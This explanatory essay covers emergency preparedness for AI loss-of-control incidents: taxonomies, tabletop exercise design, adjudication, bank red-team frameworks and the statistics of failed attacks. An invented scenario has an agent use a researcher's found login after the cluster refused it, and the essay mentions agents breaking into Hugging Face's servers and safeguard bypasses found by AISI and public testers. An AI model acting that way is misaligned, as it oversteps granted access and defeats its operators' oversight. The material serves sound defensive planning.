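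*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), sorts weaknesses in the response to such incidents into detection, escalation and containment. It finds that nobody has set clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and recommends that AI developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly.

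Gruetzemacher, who also led the study of the *Intelligence Rising* games, first asks whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. He divides the costly cases into adversarial ones, in which an AI system works against people, and accidental ones, in which it does not. He then classifies each case by how much infrastructure responders would have to shut down. Class 0 responses affect at most a single data centre, Class 1 responses restrict networks or computing facilities more widely, and Class 2 responses include emergency shutdowns of infrastructure such as electricity.

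He also draws two matrices with four cells each. The adversarial matrix plots a system's capability against how deeply it is embedded in infrastructure. One cell contains a capable system that has just escaped and still depends on computers that people can identify. Another contains a swarm of weaker agents copying themselves across consumer devices. The accidental matrix replaces capability with the speed of the failure. A fast failure in a system that isn't deeply embedded resembles a stock-market flash crash, while a slow failure in a deeply embedded one is "slow capture", in which people depend on AI for years and lose the skills to manage without it.

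Two test cases show where the four analyses part ways. Some of the entries are inferences from their definitions.

| Analysis | Sorts by | An agent wipes one company's database | People gradually become unable to manage without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues | Where control breaks down | Counts, if it breaks a safety limit | Dependence counts as a cause |
| Stix and colleagues | Economic damage | Deviation, which they do not count as loss of control | Left out as too uncertain |
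| Somani and colleagues | Stage of the response | Probably does not count, unless it could become catastrophic | Unclear |
| Gruetzemacher | Difficulty of recovery, intent, then size of response | Does not count, because people can easily regain control | Counts as accidental |

The disagreement about small incidents matters because an exercise that opens with an obvious catastrophe skips the hardest decision, which is when to start treating a small incident as an emergency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* places isolated incidents in real use at level 2 on a warning scale from 0 to 5. Stix and colleagues accept that some deviations may be early signs of something worse.

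Telling accidents apart from adversarial action is a bigger problem. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that people can reset quickly. Against an adversary, he recommends deliberate measures that stay in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. His reasoning is sound, but responders must know which kind of incident they face, and his framework doesn't cover detection or verification. If they mistake an adversary's action for an accident, they will reset the breaker and allow the adversary to act again.

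### From a list to three exercises

Suppose a company has listed six failure modes, has time for three exercises, and wants those exercises to test as many response functions as possible. In the hypothetical matrix below, a tick means that an exercise on that failure mode would seriously test that function.

| Failure mode | Detect | Find the cause | Isolate | Save evidence | Notify authorities | Warn people | Keep services running | Restore |
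|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen model weights | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Agent outside its permitted systems | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Misuse at scale | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Faulty update across many users | ✓ | | | | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Loss of monitoring | ✓ | | ✓ | | | | | ✓ |
| Dependent services fail together | | ✓ | | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so whoever steals them has the model. The row for stolen weights has no tick under "isolate" because the thief already has a copy. The last row has no tick under "warn people" because customers notice an outage for themselves. Somebody could reasonably dispute either choice.

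A greedy method picks the exercise that tests the most functions, then the one that adds the most new functions, and so on. The exercise on an agent outside its permitted systems comes first because it tests five functions. The exercises on a faulty update and on the failure of dependent services would then add two each. If the company picks the faulty update, that exercise adds warning people and restoring. The exercise on dependent services then adds the last function, keeping services running, so three exercises cover all eight functions.

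In symbols, let R(m) be the set of functions that failure mode m tests, and let f(S) be the number of different functions in the sets R(m) for all the modes in S. At each step, the method adds the mode m with the largest f(S ∪ {m}) − f(S). Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that, for k exercises,

f(greedy choice) ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)^k] × f(best choice) ≥ (1 − 1/e) × f(best choice).

The last factor is about 63%. The guarantee holds because, at any step, adding all k exercises in the best choice would close the gap between the current coverage and the best possible coverage, so at least one of them must close at least 1/k of that gap. The greedy method picks an exercise that does at least as well, so after k steps at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains. For three exercises, the guarantee is 19/27, or about 70%, so if the best choice covers eight functions, the greedy choice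 covers at least six.

With six failure modes, the company hardly needs the theorem, because it can check all 20 possible sets of three by hand. Three of those sets cover everything. The method becomes useful when a company is choosing ten exercises from fifty failure modes, because there are more than ten billion ways to do so.

The guarantee applies to the count of functions, which depends on the ticks. If someone also ticks "warning people" in the last row, two exercises are enough. The count also doesn't measure harm. The greedy choice leaves out weight theft, which may be the hardest failure to reverse, so a company might reasonably add it. Loss of monitoring is missing too, but it works well as an inject, with the screens going blank halfway through the exercise on the agent.

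### What the list leaves out

A matrix looks complete even when it is not. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each one caused the failure. The full diagram had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". People who saw it attributed 7.8% of failures to the seventh branch.

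Another group saw a diagram without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Based on the first group's answers, this group should have assigned 46.8% to "all other problems", but it assigned only 14.0%. People spread most of the missing share over the causes still shown. Expertise did not help much, since experienced mechanics were also insensitive to the omissions. People did only somewhat better when asked to think about how complete the diagram was.

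Participants in the experiment also judged a cause more important when the diagram split it into two branches. An AI company that lists five kinds of cyberattack and one kind of lost oversight may worry mostly about cyberattacks because of how it divided the list.

The obvious risk for AI is that a designer uses a published taxonomy as the list. Stix and colleagues could not estimate the cost of 28 of their 40 scenarios, so their graph leaves those out. Someone who sees only the graph has an incomplete list, like the people given the shortened diagram.

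A designer can have two teams draw up lists separately before either sees a published one. The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many failure modes both teams missed. If one team finds 20 failure modes, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are missing. Ecologists use much the same method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the teams work independently and that all failures are equally easy to think of. If the teams have read the same papers, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

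It also helps if the teams use different methods, such as FMEA for one and STPA for the other. The company can reserve one exercise for a failure that is not on the list and have someone who has never seen the list write it.

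## How a tabletop exercise is built and run

Once an organisation has chosen a failure to rehearse, it usually needs weeks to prepare the exercise. Grance and colleagues suggest starting at least a month ahead for a simple tabletop and three months ahead for a large one. The exercise typically lasts two to eight hours.

NIST's 2006 handbook divides the work into design, development of the documents, conduct and evaluation. Little of its procedure is out of date, apart from the advice to keep a backup on CD-ROM. FEMA's 2020 guidance covers much the same material but treats carrying out the corrections as a separate stage. FEMA still runs the programme behind this guidance and asked for comments on the programme's documentation in 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

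### Objectives and participants

The designers first choose which response functions to test. Three or four are plenty for one afternoon. For each function they write an objective that an observer can check.

Grance and colleagues recommend the same objectives for every tabletop, such as validating the plan's content and the participants' roles, but these are too broad to score. FEMA wants objectives that are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In its example, the staff of a fictional city have 15 minutes from the first report of a chemical spill to write and send a public alert, which an observer can check by timing them.

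The designers also decide before the exercise what counts as success, so that the data collector knows what to write down during play. Without these criteria, the data collector will probably record the liveliest argument and miss details such as when someone phoned the lawyer.

The participants should be the people with a role in the plan. An exercise about a decision needs the person who makes it, because a deputy can only say "I'd ask the director", and everyone then has to guess the answer. Grance and colleagues advise senior managers and operational staff to practise separately at first, then together to test their coordination. People who have never learned their roles should have a training session beforehand. FEMA generally keeps the exercise planners from taking part because they know the scenario.

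### The scenario and the injects

Grance and colleagues think a short scenario is often better than the very detailed one many designers assume they need, because participants given a long story tend to spend their time picking it apart. This practical objection to detail is separate from the argument about probability.

Planners put the injects in a timed list called a master scenario events list. Each entry gives the time, sender, recipient, means of delivery and exact text. In one example from Grance and colleagues, the players learn that the vehicle carrying the backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will arrive three hours late. FEMA's version also includes the response the designers expect and the objective the inject serves.

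FEMA also provides for contingency injects, which the control team holds back in case the players miss a step. For example, if nobody reacts to the first alarm, a second one goes off. These injects keep the exercise moving but can hide a failure, so the data collector should note each one. If the players act sooner than expected, the controllers record the time and do not interrupt.

In larger exercises, some of the control team play outsiders such as regulators, customers and journalists. They work from a sheet that FEMA calls the ground truth, which sets out what has actually happened in the scenario, so that they don't give conflicting accounts.

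### Play, debrief and corrections

The facilitator opens with a briefing on the scope and rules, and reminds the players that nobody will be blamed for a wrong answer. Grance and colleagues suggest seating people away from their teammates so they think for themselves. The facilitator then presents the scenario, asks an opening question and steps in when the discussion stalls or drifts from the objectives.

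A debrief, often called a hotwash, takes place immediately after play. The facilitator asks the players what they did well, where they need more training and which parts of the plan need changing. FEMA has the controllers and evaluators meet separately to compare notes. They check what happened against what the plan required and look for the reason for each difference. For example, an engineer might have called too late because the playbook gives no number for weekends, which a manager can fix.

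The evaluators draft an after-action report, and the organisations that took part agree on corrections, the people responsible and the deadlines. Somebody then has to track each correction until it is finished. FEMA's example correction is a seminar to clear up confusion about who does what in a chemical spill. The example is slightly flawed, because the deadline for working out whom to invite falls two weeks after the deadline for the final plan.

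### Deciding what happens

Players in a tabletop exercise say what they would do, and somebody has to decide whether it works. Wargamers call this adjudication. If an engineer says "I'd cut off the agent's network access", for example, the other players need to know whether the agent is now cut off. The umpires of the 1820s used tables and dice, but by the 1870s many relied on their own judgement instead because the rules were too slow (Epstein, 2026, *Thumb on the scale*).

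Each common method has a bias, and only some of the biases are obvious.

| Method | How it works | Likely bias | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator's judgement | One person announces the result | The facilitator's own beliefs, and the wish to keep the story on schedule | Write down the reason for each ruling and change facilitators between runs |
| Fixed branches | The designers write a result for each choice in advance | The designers' assumptions, since unexpected choices get pushed back into the script | Let the control team overrule the script if it gives a reason |
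| Dice | Somebody sets the odds and a die decides | The odds reflect one person's opinion, although the roll looks impartial | Announce the odds before the roll |
| Matrix game | Players give reasons why an action would or would not work, and an umpire or a vote settles it | Confident speakers and senior staff do well | Collect the reasons in writing |
| Expert control team | Several specialists rule together | Shared assumptions and deference to the most senior member | Have each expert write down the odds before anyone speaks |

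Epstein cites the wargaming researcher Stephen Downes-Martin, who argues that the adjudicator is the dominant player because everyone else has to accept the adjudicator's account of what happens. The overruled umpires before Midway are an extreme case. In a company, the facilitator may work for the head of security and be reluctant to say that their boss's plan has failed.

The wargamer Mouat offers one way to reduce this influence. Everyone privately estimates the chance that an action succeeds, all reveal their estimates at once, and the group uses the median. If five people write 10%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 70%, the median is 60%, while the one low estimate pulls the average down to 54%. On a 20-sided die, a 60% chance means rolling 9 or more. If an umpire quietly raises the target to 12, the chance falls to 45%.

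Epstein tested how much the method of setting the target number matters, using language models as judges. He took 378 player actions from nine games about AI agents that broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He kept the die rolls the same and changed only the method. Running the same model again changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes when the model could adjust the rulebook's number, and 14% to 16% when it set the number alone.

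A panel of four model judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, 24 in one direction and 16 in the other. The number of successes therefore changed by only 8, so a comparison of success rates would hide most of the reversals. Individual rulings matter because later events depend on them. One published finding from these games was based on only 15 rulings, and every re-run changed how often it appeared. The panel members also recorded how much they disagreed, but this did not help identify which rulings were fragile.

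Epstein belongs to the project whose game software he tested, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. He measured how consistent the rulings were, but consistent rulings can still be wrong. Human umpires may also vary more or less than models do. Still, a facilitator could take a simple precaution from these results. Ordinary judgement is enough for most rulings, but for the two or three that decide the ending, it is worth asking several people to estimate the odds or playing out both outcomes.

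### An invented example: an agent on the wrong computers

Everything in this example is invented. An AI developer uses 14 copies of an agent to maintain its internal software. One Tuesday afternoon, staff learn that the agent is running jobs on the research cluster, a group of computers that nobody gave it permission to use. The exercise has three objectives, timed from the first message:

1. Somebody with the authority to stop the agent joins the response within 30 minutes.
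2. Every copy of the agent stops within 60 minutes, and staff save its logs.
3. The company tells each affected outside organisation before that organisation finds out for itself.

The players are the duty engineer, the heads of infrastructure and security, a researcher who knows the model, a lawyer, a press officer and the executive who can take the agent out of service. Two members of the control team play everybody else.

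| Exercise time | Sender, recipient and means | Message | Response the designers expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:40 | Finance analyst to duty engineer, by chat | The maintenance agent is running jobs on the research cluster. Is it supposed to? | The engineer opens an incident and calls the head of security |
| 17:05 | Monitoring system to duty engineer, by automatic alert | The agent has opened files at a university that shares data with the research group | The executive joins, somebody saves the logs and somebody phones the university |
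| Ten minutes after the first order to stop | Facilitator to duty engineer, in person | Eleven copies have stopped. Three are still running on the research cluster, where the engineer has no administrative rights | The players find the person who does |
| 17:50 | University's IT manager to press officer, by phone | Your agent is in our files. What has it taken, and should we disconnect you? | One named person answers and admits what the company does not yet know |
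| 18:30 | Log analyst to everyone, on paper | One of three findings about the cause | The players review what they have done and decide what to do next |

The designers write three versions of the 18:30 message:

- **Stolen credentials.** An intruder tricked a researcher into giving away her login, then used it to send the agent to the cluster and the university.
- **Software fault.** An update at noon gave the agent the research group's permissions by mistake, and a scheduling program sent its jobs to whatever computers were free.
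- **The agent's own conduct.** The cluster refused the agent access. The agent found a researcher's login in a shared file and used it to finish its work, although nobody had told it to.

All three versions have to fit the opening. The 17:05 alert leaves out which login the agent used, because that would help reveal the cause. A sharp player will ask about it, so the control team needs a believable reason why the answer will take until 18:30.

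The company plays the opening once and the ending three times, going back to 18:30 for each new cause. This takes much less of the executives' time than three full runs. Before handing out the first finding, the facilitator has each player write down what they think went wrong.

These are the decisions that change with the cause:

| Decision | Stolen credentials | Software fault | The agent's own conduct |
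|---|---|---|---|
| What else to shut off | Everything the researcher's login opens | Every service that received the update | Other agents that run on the same model and have similar access |
| Where to discuss the response | Away from company chat, which the intruder may be reading | Company chat will do | Away from any system the agent can read |
| Whom to tell | The university and the police | The university and any other partners whose files the update exposed | The university and customers who use the same model |
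| When to restart | After replacing the logins and finding out how the intruder got in | After reversing the update and testing the result | After finding out why the agent did it and limiting its access, which could take weeks |

The channel a team uses to communicate is easy to overlook. *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain* (Hays and White, 2024) mentions it as something facilitators of cyber exercises may record, since a team can spend hours planning its response on a channel the attacker controls.

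In this scenario, four actions make sense whatever the team learns later: saving the logs, bringing in the executive, stopping every copy of the agent and phoning the university. Stopping the agent may alert an intruder, but waiting would be hard to defend while another organisation's files are open.

Suppose the company gets these results:

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to escalate to the executive | 30 minutes | 38 minutes |
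| Time to stop the last copy | 60 minutes | 84 minutes |
| University notified | Before it calls | No, it called after 70 minutes |
| Police notified, if credentials were stolen | Yes | Yes |
| Other partners notified, if an update was at fault | Yes | Yes |
| Customers notified, if the agent's own conduct was the cause | Yes | No |

The 84 minutes consist of 38 waiting for the executive, 10 for the first stop command, 21 looking for the person who controls the research cluster and 15 for the second command. The 25 minutes for the two commands are the control team's estimate, which only a drill could check. The other 59 minutes were spent trying to reach people. Even if both commands had worked instantly, the company would have met its target with only one minute to spare.

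That suggests giving the duty engineer the right to stop jobs on the research cluster. The head of infrastructure could be responsible for making this change by the end of the month and testing it on a night shift. The missed customers need a different fix, because the playbook in this story lists whom to call after a data breach but has no entry for a fault in the model itself.

### Language models as exercise writers

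Writing a timed list like this one is slow, and designers have begun to use language models for it. A model writing freely may contradict itself, for example with a 9:00 alert about a file that the attacker doesn't create until 10:00. In *Model-Based Authoring of SOC Simulation Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, Härer (2026) avoids this by first fixing the events, objects and evidence in a specification, then having the language model write only selected pieces of text.

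He tried the method on an attack that begins with a fraudulent email and ends with ransomware. The exercise had eight events, six pieces of evidence, seven alerts and 12 tasks for learners. The parts were consistent with each other, and the exercise ran in his training software. This shows that the method is feasible, but not that people learn as much from the exercise it produced as from one written by a specialist.

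*AgentBnB* (2025), a cybersecurity tabletop played in a web browser, also has language-model support. But *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) still lists model-written injects as future work, and suggests using small models that run on the organisation's own computers to avoid sending sensitive data to another company. An AI developer would also want to keep the exercise file away from its own agents, since the file describes how staff plan to stop them.

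According to the same paper, organisers put most of their effort into planning and running exercises, and too little into reflection afterwards. Faster writing does not solve this, and could make it worse if a company uses the time saved to hold more exercises and never makes the corrections.

The argument for using models anyway is mostly about cost. Hays and White estimate that hiring an outside firm for a cyber tabletop typically costs $30,000 to $50,000. They had ChatGPT 4 write and moderate an exercise about an attack on a university, and then suggest improvements. They also propose "micro-tabletops", in which one engineer practises every week on the system they look after. They illustrate these ideas with sample conversations. Weekly practice may well be good training, but an engineer practising alone won't find the gaps between departments.

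### Language models as players

Models can also replace participants, but the evidence for this use is less encouraging. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and menus of actions that students had received in four crisis simulations about the Arctic, the Middle East, Taiwan and an American wildfire.

In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time. In the second round, which the wildfire simulation did not have, they matched the students 16% to 33% of the time. Each menu had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students 17% to 33% of the time. By the second round, the models may have been no better than chance at predicting what the students would do.

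The comparison covers only 63 decisions in the first round and 45 in the second, and another group of students might also have disagreed with the first group. The models agreed with people most about the wildfire and least about the Arctic, so they may be better stand-ins for people in an emergency where everyone wants the same thing than in a contest between rivals.

All six models chose more severe actions in the second round. The students also escalated, but moderately. Yet the models' explanations were mostly about stability and cooperation and included little about how an opponent might take advantage. The models agreed with one another slightly more than with the students, so using different models as players may add less variety than it seems to.

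Comparisons with professionals are rarer. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which tests models in simulated nuclear crises, summarises a 2024 comparison of models with national-security experts in a US-China crisis scenario. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were strongly affected by how the scenario was framed, and failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents.

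This matters less for a company's tabletop than for a war game. A model can play a journalist who asks awkward questions, because the journalist only has to be plausible. But if a model plays the regulator, the company should not treat the model's responses as evidence of what the real regulator would do.

### Running the same game many times

Language models appeal as players mainly because they are fast. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a program in which models can act as the control team, the players or both, and people can take over any of these roles. Adding an instruction to include unexpected consequences was enough to produce the outside events that RAND's "nature" team used to invent. The models sometimes repeated themselves from one move to the next or made up plans that no player had proposed.

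The program was tried on HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise about AI incidents in which players draw an incident and a series of injects at random. A game takes a small group of people twenty minutes or more, but it took less than a minute when one model stood in for the whole group. This speed doesn't help when the purpose is training, because people learn during the game.

In their other test, the leaders of two fictional countries disputed a province. Hogan and Brennen ran each pairing of doves and hawks 20 times. War broke out once with two doves, 4 times with one dove and one hawk, and 14 times with two hawks. The hawks' instructions told them to pursue their aims even if this meant starting a war, so the result mostly shows that the models followed instructions.

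Hogan and Brennen warn against relying heavily on the raw probabilities. With 14 wars in 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is roughly 48% to 85%. Ten thousand runs would narrow this range to almost nothing, but the rate would still be only how often one model, given one set of instructions, writes a story that contains a war.

Runs with model players are better used to test the exercise before people play it. In the invented example, the designers could run the opening a hundred times and look for moves they had not expected. If a question about which login the agent is using comes up at 16:50 in one of those runs, they can prepare an answer before the head of security asks it.

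## How a red-team exercise tests real defences

In the invented exercise, the control team had to guess how long two commands to stop the agent would take. A red-team exercise can measure such delays, but it takes months and can do real damage, so most of its rules concern what the attackers may do and who knows about them.

Financial regulators have published detailed rules for these exercises. British regulators have used a framework called CBEST since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The European Central Bank (ECB) published its own framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018 and updated it in 2025. An EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied since January 2025 and requires "threat-led penetration testing" at financial firms that authorities select. DORA's detailed standards, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated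 Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), follow TIBER-EU's method. A bank can therefore use TIBER-EU as its handbook, although the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) points out that only the law is binding.

| | CBEST | TIBER-EU | DORA testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Firms that the regulators ask, and some that volunteer | Volunteers, and firms that use it to meet a legal duty | Firms that authorities select, including systemically important banks |
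| How often | When the regulators ask, sometimes after an incident | Normally every three years | At least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval |
| Length of the attack | About 14 weeks, including planning and review | At least 12 weeks | At least 12 weeks |
| Length of the whole test | 9 to 12 months on average | More than a year if every stage takes its full time | Much the same as TIBER-EU |

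The 12 weeks are a legal minimum under Article 11 of the DORA standards, which Springlex (2025) reproduces. The CBEST figures are averages and estimates, and the Bank of England tells firms to allow more time if the scope requires it.

### Permission, scope and secrecy

A TIBER-EU test starts when the authority notifies the bank in writing. The bank then appoints a control team, the few senior employees who know about the test. A test manager from the authority follows their work. CBEST has a similar "control group". The testers need the firm's permission for every system they attack, because without it they could be breaking Britain's Computer Misuse Act.

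The control team lists the functions the bank cannot do without, such as making payments, and the systems behind them. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) suggests a maximum of ten functions. For each system the team sets at least one "flag", an objective for the testers such as reading confidential records or being in a position to alter a payment. The testers attack the systems the bank uses every day. The contract forbids them to destroy equipment, deliberately interrupt a critical function, or bribe or threaten staff, all of which a real criminal might do.

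A separate company then studies the bank as an attacker would. It looks for leaked passwords, exposed software and careless posts by employees, and works out which criminal groups or governments might want to break in. It uses these findings to write attack scenarios, and the control team chooses at least three.

Red-team exercises depend to some extent on detailed attack scenarios, but the ECB requires these to include a threat to the availability of a service, one to the integrity of data and one to confidentiality, which are failure modes whoever the attacker is. One scenario can also be a "scenario-X", which need not follow any known threat and may use methods nobody has seen yet. Testers can depart from all the scenarios if they find a better route. The Bank of England prefers scenarios that are probable to those that are only theoretically possible. That makes sense for banks, which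 have many past break-ins to study, but a company worried about losing control of an AI agent has far fewer past incidents to study.

The defenders, or "blue team", don't know that a test is under way. According to the European Commission, staff who knew would be more alert than on a normal day, which would change the result. The firm gives the test a code name. The control team includes people at the top of the chain through which staff report security incidents, so if the defenders notice the attack and want to call the police, someone on the control team can quietly stop them.

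A covert test interrupts the response just as it is about to reach outsiders, so it cannot show whether the firm would have notified the authorities in time. A tabletop exercise is better for testing that.

Firms also have reasons to cheat. The Bank of England's examples of cheating include leaving weak systems out of scope, tipping off security staff, editing the report and pressing the testers for a good result. It expects the testers to report such behaviour to the regulator. If testers manipulate results, the firm must report them to their accrediting body.

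### The attack and its replay

The testers try to get into the network, move through it to the systems they want, capture the flags and get out again. They log everything they do and meet the control team and the test manager at least once a week. The control team can halt the test at any time if it fears damage to a system, and can suspend it if somebody discovers a real intruder.

Under CBEST, some attacks have to stop once testers reach a position from which they could destroy something. The Bank of England acknowledges that stopping there has less impact than a full test. It also says that CBEST may not be able to test some scenarios, such as flooding a service with traffic until it fails.

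The exercise continues even if the defenders catch the testers. The control team first looks for a way to continue in secret. As a last resort, the two sides work together openly, which is called purple teaming. In one version, the defenders catch the testers and then let them go so the attack can resume. Purple teaming counts towards TIBER-EU's 12-week minimum, so two banks can both report a 12-week attack even if one spent part of it cooperating with the testers. The final summary has to disclose this cooperation.

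After the attack, the control team tells the defenders what has happened. The testers have four weeks to write their report. The defenders then compare it with their own records, and within ten weeks of the end of the attack both sides replay the attack step by step. In this replay, the defenders might discover that an alarm went off on the second day and somebody closed it as a false alert. The testers also explain what else they could have done with more time. The ECB prefers that they remove their tools and back doors only after the replay, which can leave these in a working bank's systems for weeks.

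The bank then writes a repair plan that gives the cause of each weakness, the remedy and the person responsible. British regulators monitor the repairs for six to twelve months, or longer if necessary. The tests have no pass or fail result, and the ECB describes them as snapshots.

### Starting with the attackers inside

In an "assumed breach" test, the organisation gives the red team a foothold, such as an employee's laptop and login, and tests what happens next. This lets the red team test a failure mode without assuming a particular cause, such as a fraudulent email, a dishonest contractor or a software flaw.

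In the financial frameworks, if the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to the internal network, so that they can go on to the next stage. The Bank of England also calls this "de-chaining". Under TIBER-EU, a leg-up should provide only what a capable attacker could have obtained with more time and fewer ethical constraints. The control team should not hand over a flag or switch off a security control, and it must record any help it gives.

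In scenarios about dishonest employees, the attackers start inside the network. The Bank of England advises firms to consider using real user profiles and working devices for these scenarios. It values such scenarios because they test internal controls, which may be weaker than those at the network's edge.

Suppose a red team has a 20% chance of getting in without help. Four out of five tests would then end at the front door and show nothing about the defences behind it. An assumed-breach test always reaches them, but it says nothing about the door. In symbols,

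P(loss) = P(entry) × P(loss given entry).

An assumed-breach test measures only the chance that an intruder who is already inside reaches the target. If 20% of intruders get in, and half of those can reach the payment system, the chance of a loss is 10% per attempt. Anyone who reads the 50% as the bank's overall risk overstates it by a factor of five.

The result also depends on the team's foothold. A team that starts from a trainee's laptop may fail, which may reassure the directors even though a system administrator could have copied everything within hours. It is worth using a different foothold each time.

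The company in the invented exercise could give a red team the maintenance agent's login and ask it to leave a harmless file on the research cluster. The testers would not need to know whether they were simulating a thief, a software fault or the agent's own conduct. The company would learn when its monitoring system detected the activity and whether the commands to stop the agent really take 25 minutes.

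The cause still matters somewhat because it affects what the attacker can do. Fourteen copies of an agent that helped build the company's software might work faster than a few human testers and know the systems better. The company could use another AI agent as the attacker, but it would have to be sure that the agent would stay within scope, unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers.

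### What thirteen British tests found

The results of individual tests are secret, but British regulators publish a summary. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments of banks, insurers, asset managers and the companies that run financial markets. The testers successfully used 469 tactics, or about 36 per assessment.

Many of the weaknesses were ordinary. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Firms left systems unpatched, gave accounts more access than they needed, and failed to separate the computers used to develop software from those that run the business. Poorly adjusted monitoring missed attacks in their early stages.

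These findings support preparing for general failures, because a password left in a shared folder helps a criminal gang, a foreign government and a resentful employee equally.

The number 469 is harder to interpret. The Bank of England does not report how many tactics failed, so the success rate can't be calculated. Its list of attack stages starts with collecting employees' names and email addresses from public sources, so some of the successes may be very small. The 13 firms are also not a random sample of the industry, because the regulators choose most of them.

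### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that there was a way in, at least on that day and with whatever help the testers received. People tend to greatly overestimate what a failed attack proves.

Suppose a red team attacks ten times and fails every time. If each attempt independently has a probability p of success, the chance of ten failures is (1 − p)^10. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

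p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

In other words, defences that let in a quarter of all attackers would still have roughly a one-in-twenty chance of producing this perfect record.

| Independent attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

A bank that tests itself every three years would run its tenth test 27 years after its first. To bring the bound down to 1%, it would need 299 failed attacks. At 12 weeks each, run one after another, these would take about 69 years.

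Even 26% is too optimistic, because the attempts are not independent. The same testers tend to try the same methods against the same network. If ten attempts consist of two ideas tried five times each, and an idea that fails once will always fail, they count as two attempts and the bound is 78%. This supports the Bank of England's advice to use a different testing company each time. The three scenarios in a TIBER-EU test aren't independent attempts either, since one team usually carries them out over the same few months.

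Red teams are not representative of real attackers because they work under a deadline and a contract and are not allowed to blackmail anyone. A government's hackers can spend a year preparing, and criminals can try many banks and concentrate on the weakest. Real attackers will also try more than once. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an organisation that faces 20 independent attempts in a year has a 64% chance of at least one break-in.

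The reason an attack failed therefore matters. A failure is evidence of good defences if the defenders blocked or noticed the attack, but not if the testers ran out of time or reached a system they were not allowed to touch. An organisation can also have better grounds for confidence than a run of failed attacks. For example, the owner of a computer with no network connection can rule out whole classes of attack without counting attempts.

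### Attacking a plan or a judgement

Red teams in the broad sense also attack ideas. A devil's advocate argues against a plan that the group favours. In alternative analysis, which intelligence agencies use, analysts use the same evidence to argue for a different conclusion. Such a team might ask the executives in the invented exercise what they would expect to see if nobody had stolen the login.

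Some experiments support the practice. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, gave business students a case to solve. Groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. But members of the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to accept them, which matters if the same people have to carry out the plan.

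An assigned devil's advocate seems to help a group less than a member who really disagrees. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that groups with a real dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with an assigned one. A facilitator who wants someone to challenge the theory that a login was stolen should therefore look for a player who already doubts it.

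Formal techniques have a weaker record. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list possible explanations in a table and check each piece of evidence against all of them. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not. They found mixed evidence that it reduced the tendency to favour one's first idea, and some signs that it made judgements less consistent. Many of the analysts who had learned the method skipped steps.

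An alternative team can also be wrong, and its opinion is most useful when the people who asked for it don't already know what it will be. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, write its own assessment of Soviet military aims. Most of the panel's members already thought that the agency underestimated the danger. Cahn's *Team B* (1993) reports that the panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 bombers of a new type by early 1984, but the actual number was 235.

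### Outside red teams and AI developers

AI developers also hire outsiders to attack them, and some of this work resembles the banks' tests. In *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), OpenAI said that the security company SpecterOps was simulating attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems. The stated aims included better detection and response, so this counts as a red-team exercise in the sense used here. OpenAI did not publish the results.

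Developers and governments have published much more about attacks on safeguards, the filters and training meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested, though doing so was getting harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general method of getting one model to help with biological misuse, but more than seven hours for one released six months later.

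A test by Anthropic shows the problem with counting failures. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a filter that outside testers attacked for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Nobody found a single method that drew detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a newer version. Within a week, four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a single general method of the kind the earlier testers had failed to find. The two results do not contradict each other, because the newer version refused fewer harmless requests.

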